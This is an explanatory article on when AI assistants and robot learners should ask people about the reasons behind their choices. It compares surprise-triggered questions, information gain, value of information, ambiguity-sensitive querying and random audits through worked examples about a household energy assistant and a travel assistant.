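Suppose a household installs solar panels to save money, but its energy assistant attributes the purchase to concern for the climate. Panels cut both bills and emissions, so the assistant still predicted the purchase correctly and has no reason to ask why the household made it. The same can happen with insulation, better windows and a more efficient fridge.

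A household might face ten such choices, each with an option that saves 200 euros and one tonne of emissions a year. In a climate model, the tonne is worth 2.94 units of utility and the money is worth nothing. In a money model, the 200 euros are worth 2.94 units and the emissions saving is worth nothing. With β = 1, the household has a 95% chance of taking the option each time under either model. The eleventh choice is whether to take a green electricity tariff that saves a tonne but costs 200 euros more.

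| Choice | Emissions | Cost | Chance of accepting, climate model | Chance of accepting, money model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 tonne less | 200 euros less | 95% | 95% |
| 11 | 1 tonne less | 200 euros more | 95% | 5% |

If the assistant starts out 80% confident in the climate model, it is still 80% confident after ten acceptances, because both models predicted them equally well. It then gives the household a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% chance of accepting the tariff. A refusal has a 23% chance, so it still wouldn't trigger a question at a 10% threshold, though it would raise the assistant's confidence in the money model from 20% to 83%. An assistant that had only the climate model would have given the refusal a 5% chance and asked about it.

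In both cases, the household provides the evidence only if it makes the eleventh choice itself. An assistant with permission to switch tariffs would already have signed the contract. The risk also grows with the stakes. If the eleventh choice were a heating system with ten times the effect on costs and emissions, the two models would make opposite predictions, each with a probability close to 1.

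Ana's assistant has the same problem if her flights are always cheaper and faster than the train. It can predict that she will fly without knowing whether she cares about money or time.

Language models that judge answers provide a real example. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used comparisons in which experts had picked the better of two answers and explained why. They split the explanations into separate points, then had 19 models pick an answer and list their own reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. When the task was to write short adverts for a product called Tips, both models preferred the same answer as the experts. The experts and o3 noticed that the other answer left out the product's name and broke the length limit, while o3-mini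 liked the emojis and a heading with a promise to keep to the limit.

The researchers also trained a model to match the experts' choices. The share of the experts' points that it reproduced fell from 25% to 21%. When they rewarded matching reasons as well, it rose to 37%. During training, the two versions were almost equally good at picking the right answer, so someone watching only for wrong predictions could hardly have told them apart. The difference showed on two other benchmarks, where the version trained on reasons averaged 84.6% and the other 80.3%. (A model's listed reasons, like Ana's, may not be what produced its choice.)

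### What a record of surprising actions leaves out

Asking only about surprises also distorts the record of reasons. At the earlier base rates, a missing value determines 3% of Ana's trips but 19% of her train bookings. Anyone who treated the assistant's record as a fair sample of her trips would overestimate the role of missing values about sixfold. Price and duration determine 85% of her trips, but she would rarely mention them because the assistant never asks about flights. A language model summarising this record might say that she cares about emissions and cellos but not cost.

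Researchers often correct an uneven sample by weighting it. If the assistant asked about one flight in twenty, chosen at random, each answer could count twenty times. But weighting can't correct for flights the assistant never asks about. In 1,000 trips, 30 are decided by a value missing from the model. Six of those 30 are flights, and asking only about surprising trips misses all six.

The record can also create false connections between reasons. Suppose that Ana has her cello on 10% of trips and that, independently, the flight would use an old, polluting aircraft on 10% of trips. She takes the train if either is true and never otherwise. She then has the cello on 10% of the train trips where the flight would have used an old aircraft, and on all her other train trips. A model trained only on her train trips would learn that cellos and old aircraft tend not to occur together, though they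 are unrelated.

### Other rules for choosing questions

Each of the main alternatives finds some errors that surprise-triggered asking misses, and has gaps of its own:

| When to ask | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| After a surprising action | Exceptions to the model, whatever their cause | Wrong reasons behind correct predictions |
| When hypotheses predict different future choices | Wrong reasons that the model can express | Values that none of the hypotheses include |
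| When demonstrations left a feature unclear | Known features that the person neglected to show | Unknown features, and features that always vary together |
| At random | Common errors of any kind | Rare errors, unless it asks a great many questions |
| When a decision depends on the answer | Errors with a foreseeable cost | Errors that the model gives no chance of existing |

### Questions that separate the hypotheses

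The energy assistant could ask about the tariff before the choice comes up. An older method from robotics shows why that is a good question. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) had robots learn people's preferences by showing them two movements and asking which they liked better. Volume removal, a popular method at the time, chose questions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. The paper proved that two identical movements count as a perfect question by this standard. In practice, volume removal often produced nearly identical options, such as moving at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

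They chose questions by information gain instead:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big]$$

H is entropy, as before, and ω is the set of weights that describes the person. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but its answer is hard for the robot to predict.

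For the household, the assistant could compare three questions:

- **"Would you install the panels again?"** Both models give a 95% chance of yes. The two terms are equal, at 0.29 bits, so the gain is zero.
- **"Which of these two identical panels do you prefer?"** The assistant can't predict the answer, but the household has no basis for one either. Both terms are 1 bit, and the gain is again zero.
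- **"Would you pay 200 euros more a year to save another tonne?"** The first term is 0.78 bits and the second is 0.29, so the gain is 0.49 bits.

In simulations of four tasks, simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers each to questions chosen by information gain, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Real participants, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot, found the information gain questions easier.

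Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain and stop when even the best question would gain less than its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits. If the household says yes to the tariff, the assistant should stop, because a second question of the same kind would gain only 0.05 bits, but after a no it would gain 0.45 bits and be worth asking. They prove that stopping is optimal, because a later question can't be expected to gain more than the best one available now, but the proof assumes a fixed set of hypotheses. If the household bought the panels because the neighbours had some, neither model includes the real reason, and the assistant could stop with high confidence in a wrong model.

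Recent simulations of robots learning from people suggest that choosing questions well can substantially reduce how many are needed. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), reaching a 10% error rate took an estimated 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when chosen by information gain, and 413 when chosen by a method called boundary lookahead. The benefit levelled off when the reward model could not express the simulated person's preferences.

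A learner can also choose the situation in which it watches someone. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner picks the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts still in doubt. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. This version often picked mazes in which every goal was blocked. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally.

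When the environments all revealed the same things about the reward, choosing between them made no difference. Villin and colleagues also prove that the learned reward can fail in a new environment if it depends on something that none of the available ones reveal, and more demonstrations won't help. The household's first ten choices are like this, because money and emissions always favor the same option. Ana's assistant can't change the fares, but it can ask her about a trip where the train is cheaper and the flight is faster.

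### Features that demonstrations left unclear

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, the paper that gives each feature its own β, has a different way of finding questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu call it Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. In their example, someone teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. They always keep the cup upright, but it passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The model allows for both:

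$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here τ is a movement, φᵢ(τ) is its total for feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently their demonstrations took it into account. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is close to zero, so is their product, and the demonstrations look the same whichever one it is.

The procedure has five steps:

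1. The robot calculates how much each feature varied across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variance with two reference distributions, one from simulated demonstrators who were trying to satisfy the feature and one from simulated demonstrators who weren't.
3. It uses Bayes' theorem to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task.
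4. It tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and requests more demonstrations that focus on it.
5. It fits one set of weights θ to all the demonstrations. The flagged feature gets a low β in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and the other features get the reverse.

For example, suppose the variation in laptop distance is four times as probable if the person neglected that feature, and the variation in cup angle is 20 times as probable if they attended to it. Starting from even odds, there is an 80% chance that they neglected the laptop and a 95% chance that they attended to the angle. The chance that they neglected the laptop but not the angle is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%.

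The robot relies on the new demonstrations to show whether the person cares about the laptop, and never asks directly. The researchers suggest having it ask first as a possible extension, which would be closer to asking Ana for a reason.

They tested the method on a simulated arm with four relevant features: distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table, and the angle of the cup. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more on whatever the robot requested. With one neglected feature, the method learned a better reward than requests about random features did. Height above the table left the least room for improvement, because demonstrations that ignored height often happened to be good on it. With two neglected features, the advantage remained but varied between pairs of features. The method also handled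 four irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple, after the language model had filtered them out.

In the user study, 12 people who all knew the four goals each gave a real robot arm 18 demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst movement to the best. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, fell by 0.018 when it just asked, and fell by 0.016 when it first showed its own movement.

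The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, and it depended on using the separate values of β in step 5. Without them, naming the feature lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers used separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Using separate values is justified only if the robot has named the feature, because otherwise it has no information about what the person was attending to. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the effort people reported, and they did not clearly prefer it. Five chose it as their favourite, five chose seeing the robot's movement, and two chose the plain request.

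The robot always named the right feature in this study, so only the simulations tested whether it could identify that feature on its own. People could still misunderstand the robot when it named the feature. When it said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept as far away as possible.

The variance test has a more basic weakness for Ana's assistant. If all the trips on offer cost about the same, the price of her bookings will hardly vary, and the assistant could conclude that she chooses carefully by price. The test would also give a misleading result for the household's ten choices, because savings and emissions were the same each time and neither would look neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu acknowledge that their method assumes that features vary independently, which real features often don't.

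### Waiting until a decision depends on the answer

An assistant can also hold a question back until it has a decision to make. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the best decision the system can make now with the decisions it expects to make after each possible answer:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here *q* is a question, *y* is an answer, and *a* is an action. The system asks the question only if the result is greater than the penalty for asking it.

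Suppose the green tariff is worth 100 euros to a household that cares about the climate, while one that cares only about money would lose 200. If the assistant is 80% confident that the household cares about the climate, signing it up is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 euros on average, so the assistant would do so. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it signs the household up only if the household cares about the climate, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 euros on average. The question is therefore worth 40 euros, even though nothing the household did was surprising. If no such decision is coming, the question is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point more generally, stating that an answer has no value as information if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions.

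Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. In the flight task, the model saw five earlier choices and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights the user would prefer. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Some of the alternatives asked whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Surprise-triggered asking also uses a threshold, and has the same drawback of applying it equally to a bus ticket and a house purchase.

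An assistant that waits for a decision before asking can miss preferences that matter a little in each of many tasks. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example in which asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing it improves each task by 0.05. Asking isn't worthwhile for one task, but over four tasks the improvements total 0.20. The researchers simulated users who each had 27 preferences and used the same assistant for a series of tasks. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth asking about justified a question only across several tasks. A rule that considered only the current task learned 10 of these 198 preferences, while one that also counted future tasks learned 159.

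Learning more preferences wasn't always better. The best strategy with perfect knowledge of users' answers and future tasks learned only 89 of the 198, and it never needed to ask about a preference before the first task that used it. The mistake was therefore to count the benefit for only one task, not to wait until that task to ask. For users with at least one such preference, counting future tasks significantly improved the net result over 20 tasks, but not over ten. Ana's concern about emissions might be a preference of this kind, worth little on any one trip but a good deal over the years.

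### Asking at random

Random questions are a baseline that is sometimes hard to improve on. In the Dutch energy survey, choosing participants at random worked about as well as choosing those whose reasons and choices conflicted.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) found only a small advantage for carefully chosen questions. Their system, Pep, learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, someone worried about the safety of a medicine probably also wants reassurance. Pep asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their preferences. On a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the user, Pep scored 77 to 87% across four kinds of task. A method that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences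 scored 72 to 82%.

Choosing each question based on the previous answers closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and fully knowing the user's. Random questions closed 21% and needed a sixth question to reach the same level. Without the learned connections between preferences, results improved much more slowly as the system asked questions. For these simulated users, the system's ability to draw inferences from an answer mattered more than its choice of question.

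In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, however, random questions were worse than none. Users' average score after costs was 6.23 with random questions, 6.29 with no questions, and 6.76 with the researchers' own method, which spent about as much on questions as the random one. The results probably differ partly because Bose and colleagues limited the number of questions but did not charge for each one. Their system could also learn about several preferences from a single answer.

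Neither study tested random audits, meaning questions about randomly chosen actions that the model had predicted correctly. Audits are more useful when the error is common. If the model is wrong about the reason for half of Ana's flights, three audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of those flights. At the earlier base rates, a missing value explains only 0.7% of her flights, and the assistant would need about 100 audits for an even chance of including one. The assistant can therefore use audits to find errors that affect most of a person's actions, like the one about the household's motives, and surprise-triggered questions to find rare exceptions.

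The assistant would learn little from "it was cheaper and quicker", so a good audit question for Ana would be whether she would still have flown if the train had cost 50 euros less than the flight.

### A combined procedure for Ana's assistant

These methods suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. **Check the context silently.** After a surprising booking, the assistant checks that its record is correct, that the flight was running and that it had seats. If one of these explains the booking, it doesn't need to ask.
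2. **Wait for a repeat if waiting is cheap.** The assistant asks Ana to confirm the first train booking and saves "why?" for the second, unless she travels too rarely for waiting to be worthwhile.
3. **Ask if the answer would change a later decision.** The assistant should count all the trips on which it could use the answer. If Ana is about to close her account, or it would show her both trains and flights anyway, it has little reason to ask.
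4. **Spend a few questions on expected actions.** The assistant should pick these at random and record the chance it had of picking each one, so that it can weight the answers. It should ask some of them early, while there are still many trips on which to use what it learns.

The designer has to set aside the questions for step 4 in advance. An assistant that is sure why Ana flies will calculate that asking her is worthless, so the test in step 3 would rule out every audit, including those that would show the assistant was wrong.

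The earlier calculation for 1,000 travellers gives a rough estimate of how these methods change the number of questions. Waiting for a second train booking cut the number from 127 to 51 and still reached 19 of the 24 people with a missing value. If silent checks also explain half of the bookings due to unseen circumstances, the number falls to 44 and the questions still reach the same 19 people. Auditing 2% of the travellers who flew on their first trip adds about 17 questions, for a total of 61. If the model were wrong about a quarter of those flyers, the chance that all 17 audits would miss the error would be less than 1%.

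This procedure is a synthesis that no study has tested as a whole, and its numbers are invented. The steps could also affect one another. For example, the audits might make questions about trains feel less like criticism, because Ana would know that the assistant sometimes asks about flights too.
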